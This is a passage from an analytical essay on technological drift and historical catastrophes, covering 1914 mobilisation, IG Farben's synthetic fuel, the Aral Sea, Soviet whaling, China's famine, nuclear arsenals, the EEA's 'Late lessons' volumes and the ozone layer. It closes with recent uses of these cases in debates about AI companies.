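The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that Germany wanted a continental war while it could still win one. If he is right, the exact order of the mobilisations hardly matters, and the railways were only a means to a war Germany already wanted.

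Stevenson (1999), in *War by timetable?*, focuses on the race to build railways before the war rather than the mobilisation timetables of July 1914. Russia was using French loans to lay track towards its western border, and by about 1917 its army would have been able to assemble too quickly for Germany's Schlieffen Plan to work. This gave German generals a reason to prefer war soon. In this explanation, railways contributed to the war through an arms race in which governments kept making choices.

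General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who headed the Russian army's mobilisation section, wrote in 1923 that war could have been avoided in 1914 if certain other men had been running the Russian military. He had an interest in blaming his superiors, but the men he had in mind were real generals with more cautious views.

The First World War was a catastrophe in both scale and speed. Only five days passed between Russia's secret preparations and its general mobilisation. The technological imperative helps explain why a quarrel in the Balkans spread to Belgium within days, but it is much less helpful in explaining why leaders in several capitals accepted the risk of war over Serbia. The 1914 case therefore only partly meets the test of cause.

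### A chemical company and the Nazi state

In 1969 Thomas Hughes, the historian of technology whose work Doug Hill drew on, published a study of hydrogenation, a way of making petrol by treating coal with hydrogen at high pressure. The study developed the idea of technological momentum, the tendency of a large technical enterprise to continue in the direction for which it already has the factories, skills and research staff. Unlike lock-in, which makes a technology hard for society to leave, momentum leads the technology's builders to look for more to build.

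As Sundin recounts in *Syntetisk bensin*, Hughes began with the Nuremberg trials, where prosecutors accused executives of the German chemical company IG Farben of conspiring with the Nazis to prepare for war. He thought this explanation partly wrong. The company's chemists had learned to work at high pressure by making ammonia, and when fertiliser alone did not keep them busy after the First World War, they turned to methanol and then to petrol. In 1927 the company built a plant at Leuna that could soon make 300,000 cubic metres of synthetic petrol a year, roughly as much petrol as Sweden imported. Oil prices fell during the Depression, and the project needed a customer willing to buy synthetic petrol even though natural petrol was cheaper.

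The Nazis at first seemed unlikely to be that customer. They campaigned against IG Farben and denounced its head, Carl Bosch, as a liberal, according to HKW's *The Magnifying Glass*. The company had already asked the government before Hitler's to protect it against losses, according to Krammer's *Fueling the Third Reich* (1978). It then agreed a ten-year contract with the Nazis that guaranteed prices and sales. In return, it promised to make 350,000 tonnes a year by the end of 1935 and to hand over any large excess profit.

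This is a good example of managers finding a new mission for equipment they already had. It is more convincing because Bosch disliked the Nazi regime, yet took much the same steps as an admirer might have taken. Hayes argues in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch* that Bosch opposed the Nazis because of how he understood his industry and his country, but that the same outlook laid the groundwork for their use of German chemistry.

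By Sundin's figures, German plants made more than three million cubic metres of synthetic petrol in 1944, most of it for aircraft. The Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* argues that without petrol made from coal, Germany could not have fought as it did. IG Farben also used prisoners from Auschwitz to build a synthetic rubber and fuel plant next to the camp, and around 25,000 of them died.

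Hayes calls Hughes's study path-breaking but considers it superseded by his own later research, and cites evidence that the company still had not recovered its costs by 1945. Sundin accepts that momentum may explain the German case, but objects that Britain, Italy, Japan, South Africa and others wanted synthetic petrol too. Swedish engineers, who had no idle high-pressure plant to use, spent years trying to make it from wood because their country depended on imported oil.

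Momentum helps explain why IG Farben signed the contract. But Britain and Sweden pursued the same process without preparing to conquer their neighbours, so momentum cannot explain what Germany did with the fuel. The Nazi state was also willing to coerce companies. Krammer reports that in 1934 the Ministry of Economics forced the brown-coal companies to join a combine and pay for new fuel plants. The government would probably have compelled IG Farben as well if it had hesitated. Reverse adaptation therefore contributed to the collaboration, but Hitler deliberately chose war and is responsible for it.

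### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, on the border of Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the fourth-largest lake in the world. Two rivers kept it full by carrying meltwater from the mountains across the desert. Soviet planners diverted more and more of that water to cotton fields. Many of the canals were unlined ditches through sand, so much of the water soaked away before it reached the cotton.

The Aral Sea split in two in the late 1980s, and by 2007 it covered only about a tenth of its former area. Fishermen had landed more than 40,000 tonnes a year in the late 1950s, but by the early 1980s the water had become so salty that commercial fishing ended. Wind now blows salt and farm chemicals off the dry seabed. Doctors in Karakalpakstan, the part of Uzbekistan nearest the sea, have reported high rates of anaemia and lung disease. Poverty and bad drinking water contribute to both. Nobody has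 a reliable estimate of how many people the loss of the sea has killed.

The geographer Philip Micklin, whose 1988 article in *Science* made the Aral Sea disaster widely known abroad, showed that Soviet experts had expected the sea to shrink. Some calculated that a cubic metre of river water was worth far more on a field than in the sea, and the planners gave up the sea knowingly. The experts did not expect dust from the exposed seabed, because they thought the salt would form a hard crust.

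Reverse adaptation is easier to see in the institutions that grew around irrigation. When the rivers began to run low, the Soviet water ministry proposed diverting Siberian rivers south, which would have given its builders decades of work. Meanwhile, officials in Uzbekistan met their cotton targets partly by reporting cotton that did not exist.

The irrigation also outlasted the people who had ordered it. The historian Maya Peterson showed in *Pipe Dreams* (2019) that engineers under the tsars already wanted to turn Central Asia's deserts into cotton fields. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Uzbekistan kept its state cotton quotas until 2020. Three very different governments therefore pursued much the same policy, which is fairly strong evidence of drift or lock-in, though each also wanted the money from cotton and could order farmers to grow it.

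Part of the damage was reversible. In 2005 Kazakhstan, with a loan from the World Bank, finished a dam about 13 kilometres long to hold water in the small northern sea. The sea rose within months, much sooner than engineers had expected, and became less salty. Fishermen caught about 1,360 tonnes in 2006 and about 7,100 tonnes in 2016. But in the south, the eastern basin dried out completely in 2014. Refilling it would require farmers to give up much of the irrigation that millions of people now depend on.

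The drying of the Aral Sea is a catastrophe by the test of reversibility, at least in the south. The death toll would not reach ten million on any plausible count. It is only partly a case of drift, because planners chose to let the sea dry up, but later governments inherited canals, towns and jobs that made the choice very hard to undo.

### Soviet whaling

Soviet planners set targets for whales as well as for cotton. The Soviet Union signed the international convention on whaling in 1946, and its fleets began secretly breaking the rules two years later. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, used formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and biologists to estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales, a third of which the government never reported. It reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Antarctic, but the true number was 48,721.

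The whaling expanded after the Second World War partly because the country badly needed fat and oil. By the 1960s the crews were pursuing the target for its own sake. Crews that met it earned a bonus of 25 to 60 percent of salary, while workers who fell short could easily lose their well-paid jobs. Planners often set the next year's target at the catch the fleet had just achieved, so each success required a bigger catch the following year, even though the number of whales was falling.

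In 1966 inspectors on the factory fleet *Dalniy Vostok* found that 73 percent of its catch broke the rules, and the fleet still missed its target. Two years later the fleet received two coded telegrams at once, a complaint about illegal catches and a suggestion to add 12,000 tonnes to the plan. After further instructions from the ministry, the inspectors agreed to help meet the target.

The secrecy also misled other countries. Soviet crews were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific but reporting them as males. The International Whaling Commission, which set the limits, concluded that whalers were taking too many males and lowered the minimum size so that they would catch more females, even though females were already the ones in trouble.

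In 1962, some Soviet scientists working at sea wrote that three humpback whale populations around Australia and New Zealand had been almost completely wiped out. The large illegal Soviet catches continued for another ten years, until the International Whaling Commission brought in international observers.

Technology may not have had much to do with this. Ivashchenko and Clapham blame the planning system, but also stress that other nations' poorly managed legal whaling devastated whale populations. Soviet whalers killed less than a fifth of the nearly three million whales taken worldwide in the twentieth century. A fleet from any country had reason to take a whale before a competitor did.

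But reverse adaptation explains what was peculiar about the Soviet whaling fleets. The Soviet Union launched five new fleets between 1959 and 1963, while British and Norwegian companies were starting to sell theirs. A company that could not find enough whales would lose money and leave the business. Soviet managers did not need to make a profit, but they had to keep a fleet busy and meet a catch target. The science site Inverse reports that crews working at reckless speed wasted much of the meat and fat, which suggests that the original purpose mattered little by then.

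The damage lasted longer in some whale populations than in others. Humpbacks off eastern Australia have recovered to tens of thousands. Soviet crews probably killed most of the remaining right whales in the eastern North Pacific. That population was later estimated at about 30 and may never recover.

### Grain quotas in China

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 was far deadlier, and it also involved officials pursuing higher numbers. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly. Officials merged farms into communes and sent tens of millions of peasants to build dams or make steel in small furnaces. Much of the steel was useless. Officials also competed to report implausibly large harvests. The government first announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was about 200 million.

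Officials then collected grain as if the reports were true. The harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes in 1959, but the state took more grain than the year before and exported over four million tonnes. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign. Mao dismissed him and began a purge, and lower officials learned not to mention hunger. The government did not cut its grain collections substantially or start large imports until 1961.

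China's famine of 1959–1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, according to estimates cited by the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared. In a 2015 paper, they found that rural areas that grew more grain per person had higher death rates, although regions with more food normally suffer less from famine. They attributed this to the state's grain quotas. The state took a larger share from places it expected to be productive, and it could not adjust when harvests there fell short.

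China's famine under Mao looks somewhat like reverse adaptation. A government that could not observe millions of villages relied on a formula, and officials enforced it even after it stopped serving any sensible purpose. The Soviet famine of 1932–33, which killed several million people, also followed grain collections that the state would not reduce enough in time. Two famines under similar systems suggest that Mao's personality does not fully explain the Chinese one.

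Still, politics explains more of the famine than technology does. James Kung and Shuo Chen found in 2011 that provincial leaders with the most to gain from promotion took more grain from their peasants. No machine or technical network required this. Peng had also given the leadership a clear chance to stop, and Mao refused it. A different leader in 1959 could have cut the quotas and opened the granaries, so the famine fails the test of cause. It was a catastrophe by scale and speed, but a definition of technological drift broad enough to include it would also include any bureaucracy with a target.

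### Nuclear arsenals

Winner described managers who discover a crisis to justify their own growth. He said this worked best for defence systems on two continents, where each side could point to the other, and called it "the perfect circle". In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built a huge force of its own. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

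The strategist Albert Wohlstetter rejected this idea of a spiral in 1974. He showed that American forecasts in the 1960s had often underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build, and that American spending on strategic weapons had been falling. He was right that the two sides did not simply copy each other, but weapons makers and military services on each side had their own reasons to build more, which is enough for reverse adaptation to occur.

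Around 1960, American officers prepared a single main plan for nuclear war, under which the United States would attack the Soviet Union and China together. David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked what would happen if China had stayed out of the war. The planners had no good way to leave China out of the attack. Like Moltke's staff in Germany in 1913, they had made one course of action efficient and neglected the alternatives.

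Most of the documented near misses came from false warnings, accidents or confusion at sea:

- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small signalling charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one member of the crew, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other witnesses dispute parts of this.
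- In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland. It had been flying there to check that the base's warning radar was still standing.
- In November 1979 someone fed a training exercise into the American warning system, and officers saw what looked like a full Soviet attack. They checked other sensors and found nothing after about six minutes.
- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, although he could not be sure.

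A Chatham House report counted 13 near uses of nuclear weapons between 1962 and 2002. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that safety measures could create danger. If a bomb had exploded in the Thule crash, for example, it would have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft watching it, which would have looked like a surprise attack. Sceptics such as John Mueller reply that people checked each alarm and that leaders had no wish to fight. A false alarm that people catch within minutes may show that the checks work. But Petrov relied on his own judgement, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

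The two atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people, and leaders ordered those attacks deliberately. No nuclear war has followed, so nuclear weapons have killed far fewer people than cars or coal smoke. This count does not measure the risk of a future nuclear war, because it would be just as low the day before one began.

The alternative is to multiply the chance of a war by the number of people it would kill. Suppose that in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet test in 1949 there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that would kill 500 million people. The chance of at least one such war would have been about 7 percent, and the expected toll about 37 million, well above the threshold for catastrophe. If the yearly chance was 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would have been less than 4 million. Nobody knows the chance to within a factor of ten, so it is unclear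 whether the expected toll exceeds the threshold. The calculation also leaves out any benefit. Some historians think that fear of these weapons prevented a third world war, and if they are right, the number of lives saved could exceed the expected toll.

Governments have reduced some of the danger. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and banned most nuclear tests, which supports Winner's idea that extreme danger can lead to control. Stockpiles have fallen to about 12,000 warheads, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and China is building more. The United States alone had spent more than $5 trillion on its arsenal by 1996. The arsenals have so far been a costly misdirection, but they could still become a catastrophe by every measure within hours.

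### What the worst cases have in common

The car-centered city is a clearer example of drift than any of these cases. Soviet whaling comes closest to passing the test of cause, and the nuclear build-up largely passes it. Drift and the technological imperative contributed to the war of 1914 and to the persistence of Central Asian cotton. In the synthetic fuel case, they explain a company's conduct but not the war, and they explain little about the Chinese famine. In the deadliest cases, somebody with power made a decision that others around them opposed or could have made differently.

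The slow cases mostly lacked the political conditions in which these disasters happened:

| Case | Coercive state | Military competition | Could the people harmed object in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation in 1914 | In some countries | Yes | Hardly, within five weeks |
| Synthetic fuel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aral Sea | Yes | No | No, until the late 1980s |
| Soviet whaling | Yes | No | The main victims were whales |
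| Chinese famine | Yes | Not mainly | No |
| Nuclear arsenals | On one side | Yes | Partly, through protest and elections |

Military competition made 1914 and the nuclear arsenals dangerous because each side feared what would happen if it slowed down alone. A carmaker would have had the same fear about losing sales if it alone fitted speed governors, but its government could require every carmaker to fit them, while no authority could impose a common limit on Russia and Germany.

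The lack of feedback matters even without an arms race. Dutch parents blocked streets and got them rebuilt, but fishermen on the Aral Sea had no comparable way to stop a canal. When Soviet writers and scientists gained more freedom to protest in the 1980s, they campaigned against the diversion of the Siberian rivers, and the government dropped the plan in 1986. In the slow cases, too, correction was weakest for those who could not complain, such as farmed chickens and the people who will live with today's carbon dioxide in 300 years.

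These features can't be used to predict disaster precisely. All six cases were chosen because they ended badly or still might, which leaves out coercive states and arms races that did little harm. Britain and Germany, for example, raced to build battleships until about 1912, when Germany largely stopped trying to catch up. Democracies with a free press also entered the war in 1914. But the comparison does give less reason to expect that harm will be corrected once it is measured, as the slow cases seem to suggest. Societies corrected leaded petrol, DDT and city smoke after somebody measured the harm, published the result and defended it against critics. Soviet biologists measured the collapse of the humpback whale population just as carefully, but their government kept the reports secret.

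## Reviews of many technologies and models of harm averted

Many warnings were public for decades before anyone acted. The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, collected such cases in the two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, from 2001, has 14 case histories. The 750-page second volume, from 2013, adds 20 case studies, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, a notice from a UN disaster programme.

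Both volumes argue for the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on reasonable grounds for concern without waiting for proof. Europe and the United States often disagreed about it. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency hoped the first volume would help each side understand the other.

### How the agency chose its cases

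The first volume covers hazards such as X-rays, asbestos and mad cow disease. The second adds others, including mercury poisoning, insecticides that harm honeybees, and mobile phones. The editors took advice on what to include from several groups, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational-health scientists that the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff helped to found. They then approached authors who had already studied a case at length. One was Masazumi Harada, who had worked on mercury pollution throughout his career and co-wrote the chapter on mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. For the second volume, authors built their chapters around seven set questions, and other experts reviewed the chapters.

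This approach produces well-informed history but not a representative sample. The European Environment Agency says that most of its cases are "false negatives", in which people had an early warning and took no preventive action. A chemical that never hurt anyone had almost no chance of being included. The preface to the second volume mentions 100,000 chemicals in commercial use, and nobody knows how many of them would have qualified for a chapter, so the two volumes can't provide a failure rate.

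These reviews are also a slightly awkward fit for drift, which is about what technologies do in combination. Meynen (2013), in *Late lessons from early warnings hard facts soft conclusions*, calls the second volume a must-read but objects that it studies each hazard in a separate chapter. A book with one chapter on lead and another on DDT will mostly leave out such combined effects.

### How long correction took

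The second volume concludes that the time from the first scientific warning to effective action was often 30 to 100 years. Some lags were shorter:

| Hazard | First credible warning | Correction | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898: a factory inspector reports that the dust injures workers | 1999: ban on the remaining uses | 101 years |
| PCBs, oily chemicals used in electrical equipment, in the United States | 1937: researchers link them to liver damage | 1979: ban on manufacture | 42 years |
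| Mercury at Minamata | 1956: doctors report a new disease, and investigators soon suspect a factory's waste | 1968: the factory stops using the process responsible | 12 years |

These numbers depend heavily on the dates chosen. Britain passed its first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, which would cut the lag to 33 years if the rules had worked, but they covered only some factories and inspectors enforced them poorly. The early evidence on PCBs concerned workers who handled them. The chemist Sören Jensen first found PCBs in Swedish wildlife in 1966, and counting from then gives a lag of 13 years.

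A short lag can also do terrible harm. During the 12-year lag at Minamata, the chemical company Chisso poisoned thousands of people who ate fish from the bay.

The first volume reports a Dutch estimate of the harm caused by delay in banning asbestos. The Netherlands banned it in 1993. By 1965, 67 years after the British inspector's warning, scientists had a plausible but unproven case that the fibres caused a rare cancer of the lung lining. Even a ban that year would have avoided about 34,000 of the roughly 52,600 deaths and illnesses expected between 1969 and 2030, and saved 19 billion euros.

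The agency gives several reasons why people waited. The problems were new and hard to understand, officials evaluated the evidence poorly or inconsistently, and leading companies and scientists resisted the warnings. Government institutions also tended to favour the status quo and the short term. But the agency puts most of the blame for the historical harms on "irresponsible corporations".

If that is right, many of these cases fail the test of cause, because someone chose to hide or ignore the harm. In 1959 Chisso's own doctor fed factory waste to a cat and saw it develop the disease, and the company kept the result secret. But the Japanese government wanted its chemical industry to grow, which gave officials a reason to doubt the evidence even if nobody lied to them, so that part of the delay looks more like reverse adaptation.

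The agency's tone has made some readers suspicious. A critic on the business site Cambridge Network objected that the preface to the second volume, which complains of "corrosive pathologies of inequality", is not written in the language of science. The complaint is fair about the preface, but it doesn't affect historical facts such as the date on which an inspector reported asbestos dust.

### False alarms

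A government can also make the opposite mistake and restrict something harmless. The first volume's editors asked people in industry for examples to include. These contacts pointed to *Facts Versus Fears*, a 1998 American publication that listed about 25 supposedly unfounded scares, but declined to write up the best half dozen. The editors ended up with two tentative candidates, a ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the Y2K computer bug.

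Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner took up the question properly in the second volume, building on a 2007 paper they had written with Martin Krayer von Krauss. They searched the literature and interviewed experts on regulation, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if a government had acted as a precaution and later evidence had shown the action to be unnecessary. Four cases qualified:

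- In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu after a soldier died of it. The epidemic never came, and several hundred people developed a paralysing illness after the vaccine. Some of them died.
- Regulators moved against the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later found that the mechanism did not apply to humans.
- Governments restricted the use of radiation to kill microbes in food, out of a fear for consumers' health that proved unfounded.
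- A fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the American maize crop in 1970. Officials prepared for another epidemic in 1971, and it did not happen.

Hansen and Tickner rejected the other 84. Many involved real risks, and in others the evidence was still unsettled. Some alarms never led to regulation, and in a few cases the precaution reduced one risk while increasing another. They concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

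The result is useful mainly for answering people who recite long lists of foolish scares. Fewer than 5 percent of the alleged false alarms turned out to be false alarms, but the share of all precautionary rules that were unnecessary is unknown because nobody counted the rules. The agency says false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but it is comparing two hand-picked lists.

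Critics of precaution have better arguments than their lists of alleged false alarms. For *But Is It True?* (1995), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and his students examined a series of environmental scares, and he judged most of the claims weak or false, so applying different standards to the same kind of case can give a very different answer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids everything, because regulation also creates risks. Germany's retreat from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident is a strong example. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that it led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal-fired power stations ran more. Hansen and Tickner's rules would class the retreat as a trade between two risks rather than a false alarm, since reactors do carry some risk, but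 that classification doesn't reduce the harm from the coal smoke.

Some of the second volume's contested warnings have held up better than others since 2013, which suggests that early warnings are worth investigating even though a fair number will be wrong. Its chapter on mobile phones treats brain tumours as an early warning that governments should heed, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization, by Ken Karipidis and colleagues, pooled 63 studies and found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer. The European Union, however, has since banned the outdoor use of three insecticides because of the danger to bees, and has banned the plastic ingredient bisphenol A from food packaging.

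### The ozone layer

The first volume also includes chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which came close to doing far more damage than anything else in the collection. In the 1920s, home refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their kitchens. In 1928 a team led by Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had discovered leaded petrol, found that CFCs could cool a refrigerator without burning or poisoning anyone. Midgley demonstrated this to chemists in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics.

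James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an extremely sensitive detector, measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s. He found them everywhere he looked and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. His conclusion was reasonable, since CFCs are inert at ground level.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gases eventually went. In June 1974 they published their answer in *Nature*. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the form of oxygen that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet light, in two steps:

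Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again. A single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it.

Americans bought fewer spray cans, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978, only four years after the warning. But other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production had returned to about its earlier level. The danger also seemed to be shrinking. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because it saw no market for a more expensive chemical that no law required.

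In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds in the polar stratosphere that turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them.

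Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, before researchers had firmly established that chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole. At first the treaty only required countries to halve their use of CFCs. But its design was unusually good, because members could tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty, and they restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990, rich countries also paid poorer ones to replace CFCs. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Every country has now joined the treaty.

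The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades in the air. In 2022 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The recovery still needs protection. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues discovered that someone was making one of the banned gases again, and other researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after the findings became public. Some of the gases that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments extended the treaty to cut those too.

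CFCs pass the test of cause better than asbestos does. Midgley was trying to save lives, and any refrigerator company would have welcomed the discovery. Industry later argued against regulation, but for more than 40 years there had been no warning for it to suppress.

### The world avoided

In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere modeled what would have happened to the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol. Their model combined the chemistry and circulation of the atmosphere, and they let CFCs and related gases grow by 3 percent a year, roughly what forecasters had expected before governments acted. In the simulation, the world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. Around the middle of the century, the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole began in the tropics. By the end of the run, the summer sun in a city such as Washington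 would cause sunburn in about five minutes.

Other researchers used similar counterfactuals to estimate what this would do to people and the climate:

| Study | Comparison | Estimated harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) | The ozone layer in 2013, with and without the treaty | An Antarctic hole that would have been 40 percent larger |
| van Dijk and colleagues (2013) | Skin cancer worldwide | About 2 million cases a year by 2030 |
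| US Environmental Protection Agency (2020) | Americans born between 1890 and 2100 | 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million deaths from them and 63 million cataracts |
| Young and colleagues (2021) | Global temperature in 2100 | About 2.5°C of extra warming |

Paul Young and colleagues attributed about 1.7°C of the estimated 2.5°C of extra warming directly to CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases. The other 0.8°C would have come from carbon dioxide that forests and crops failed to absorb because strong ultraviolet light had damaged their leaves. Adding 2.5°C to the 2.7°C that Climate Action Tracker expects under current policies would be a catastrophe by almost any test.

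These models are probably right about the chemistry, since the same equations reproduce the ozone hole that satellites observed. Their assumption that production would have kept growing by 3 percent a year is much weaker, because annual production would then have been about ten times as large in 2065 as in 1987. It is hard to believe that governments would have allowed this while their citizens were getting sunburned in five minutes. Without the Montreal Protocol, they would more likely have signed a treaty ten or twenty years later, after much more damage. The estimate by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues is more reliable because it assumes only that nobody acted before 2013.

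The deaths are harder to judge than the ozone loss. The American figure of 2.3 million is below the 10 million threshold for a catastrophe by scale. Scaling it up to the whole world would be misleading, because many Americans have pale skin, which burns more easily. But the figure leaves out any deaths from failed harvests or extra warming, which could easily have outnumbered the deaths it counts.

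### Chlorine, bromine and luck

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought mankind had been extremely lucky to avoid far worse ozone loss. Industry can make compounds similar to CFCs from bromine, a close chemical relative of chlorine. Crutzen said in his Nobel lecture that, atom for atom, bromine is almost 100 times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine. Later estimates put the figure at about 60. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he argued, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. Nobody had thought about what chlorine or bromine would do in the ozone layer before 1974.

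Crutzen was describing a real possibility. Companies did make bromine compounds for fire extinguishers, and they sold one of them as a refrigerant for very cold freezers. But industry had reason to prefer chlorine, which is far more abundant and cheaper, so the choice depended less on chance than Crutzen's story suggests. It does seem to be pure luck that the cheaper element was also safer for the ozone layer, since no engineer in 1928 chose chlorine for that reason.

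People were also lucky in how they noticed the ozone damage. The British had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to refrigerators. Lovelock's detector already existed when someone needed it. The worst damage appeared first over a continent where hardly anyone lives, so it frightened governments before it hurt many people.

Luck also helped in other cases. Catalytic converters helped end the use of leaded petrol, and the Soviet collapse helped shrink the Black Sea's dead zone.

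The Montreal Protocol still took deliberate effort. Rowland spent more than a decade defending the theory in public, and diplomats agreed to cuts while the science was still uncertain. But societies were lucky to have that much time to respond. The ozone case therefore offers only limited reassurance, because even a society with more chemists and better treaties can't control how quickly the next dangerous substance causes harm.

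### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British philosopher of technology David Collingridge argued that corrections generally come late because people can't foresee what harm a technology will do early in its life, when it is easy to change. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive.

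The first half of the dilemma fits CFCs, but it fits the agency's other historical cases surprisingly badly. The British inspector reported asbestos dust when the industry was still small, and three scientists predicted the effects of leaded petrol, one of Collingridge's own examples, within a few years of its invention. In these cases people had the knowledge but lacked the power or the will to use it. However, the agency was looking for early warnings, so technologies whose harms took everyone by surprise are probably more common than its two volumes suggest.

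The second half holds for the car-centered city and for fossil energy, but not for CFCs, which were in hundreds of millions of refrigerators by 1987. CFCs differed because chemists could make another gas that did the same job, and owners didn't have to move house or change how they lived. Governments also had few producers to deal with, since perhaps a few dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs. How widely a technology has spread therefore seems to matter less than whether something else can replace it.

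Collingridge would have accepted much of this. He advised against relying on forecasts and favoured technologies that are easy to correct, such as those that come in small units and are quick to build. A government that follows this advice does not need to know what will go wrong, but it has to turn down some large projects that would have worked well, as France's reactors mostly did.

### Tenner's acute and chronic problems

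In *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), a study of what he called revenge effects, the historian Edward Tenner made the more hopeful claim that technology tends to replace sudden disasters with slow, persistent problems that need constant attention. For example, modern medicine saves people from infections and heart attacks, and they then live for years with chronic illness. Tenner also thought disasters had the advantage of shocking people into acting, whereas slow problems are easy to put off.

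CFCs fit Tenner's pattern closely. They ended the kitchen poisonings but began a slow loss of ozone. The Green Revolution also fits, since it made famine less likely but left farmers with polluted water and shrinking aquifers. If Tenner is right, we would expect most harm from new technology to build up over decades, and societies to correct it late but before it becomes overwhelming. The agency's long lags are consistent with that.

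But the exchange can also go the other way, from frequent small harms to rare large ones. For much of the twentieth century, American foresters tried to put out every forest fire quickly. Dead wood built up, and the fires that escaped were larger and hotter. Nuclear arsenals may have replaced frequent wars between great powers with a small yearly chance of an enormous one. Ozone loss was chronic only because of the chemistry. If industry had used bromine in place of chlorine, as Crutzen imagined, people with the same intentions would have caused an acute disaster. Tenner's pattern fits many technologies fairly well, but that is no reason to think the next one must follow it.

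### The two volumes and AI

Writers on AI have begun to use the agency's cases. In *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026) cites the second volume to argue that AI companies are misleading the public as tobacco companies did, and sees no reason to assume that their industry is different. This history justifies checking what companies say about their own products, but it can't establish that any particular company is lying, because the agency mostly chose industries that had already done harm.

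Andrew Maynard, a risk scientist who co-wrote the second volume's chapter on nanotechnology with Hansen, Tickner and others, published a longer comparison in September 2026. He was responding to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang had told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI safety is an engineering problem which the companies building AI are well placed to solve, and that alarm about AI is itself harmful. *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI* (Maynard, 2026) gathers several analyses that test Huang's view against the two volumes. The analyses draw 72 questions and warning signs from the case histories, for use on any technology, and consider where the cases support Huang, where they challenge him and where they do not apply to AI.

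Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 did much of the work at Maynard's request, and he reviewed it. By design, the comparison with Huang excludes Maynard's own opinions, so it is not simply his verdict.

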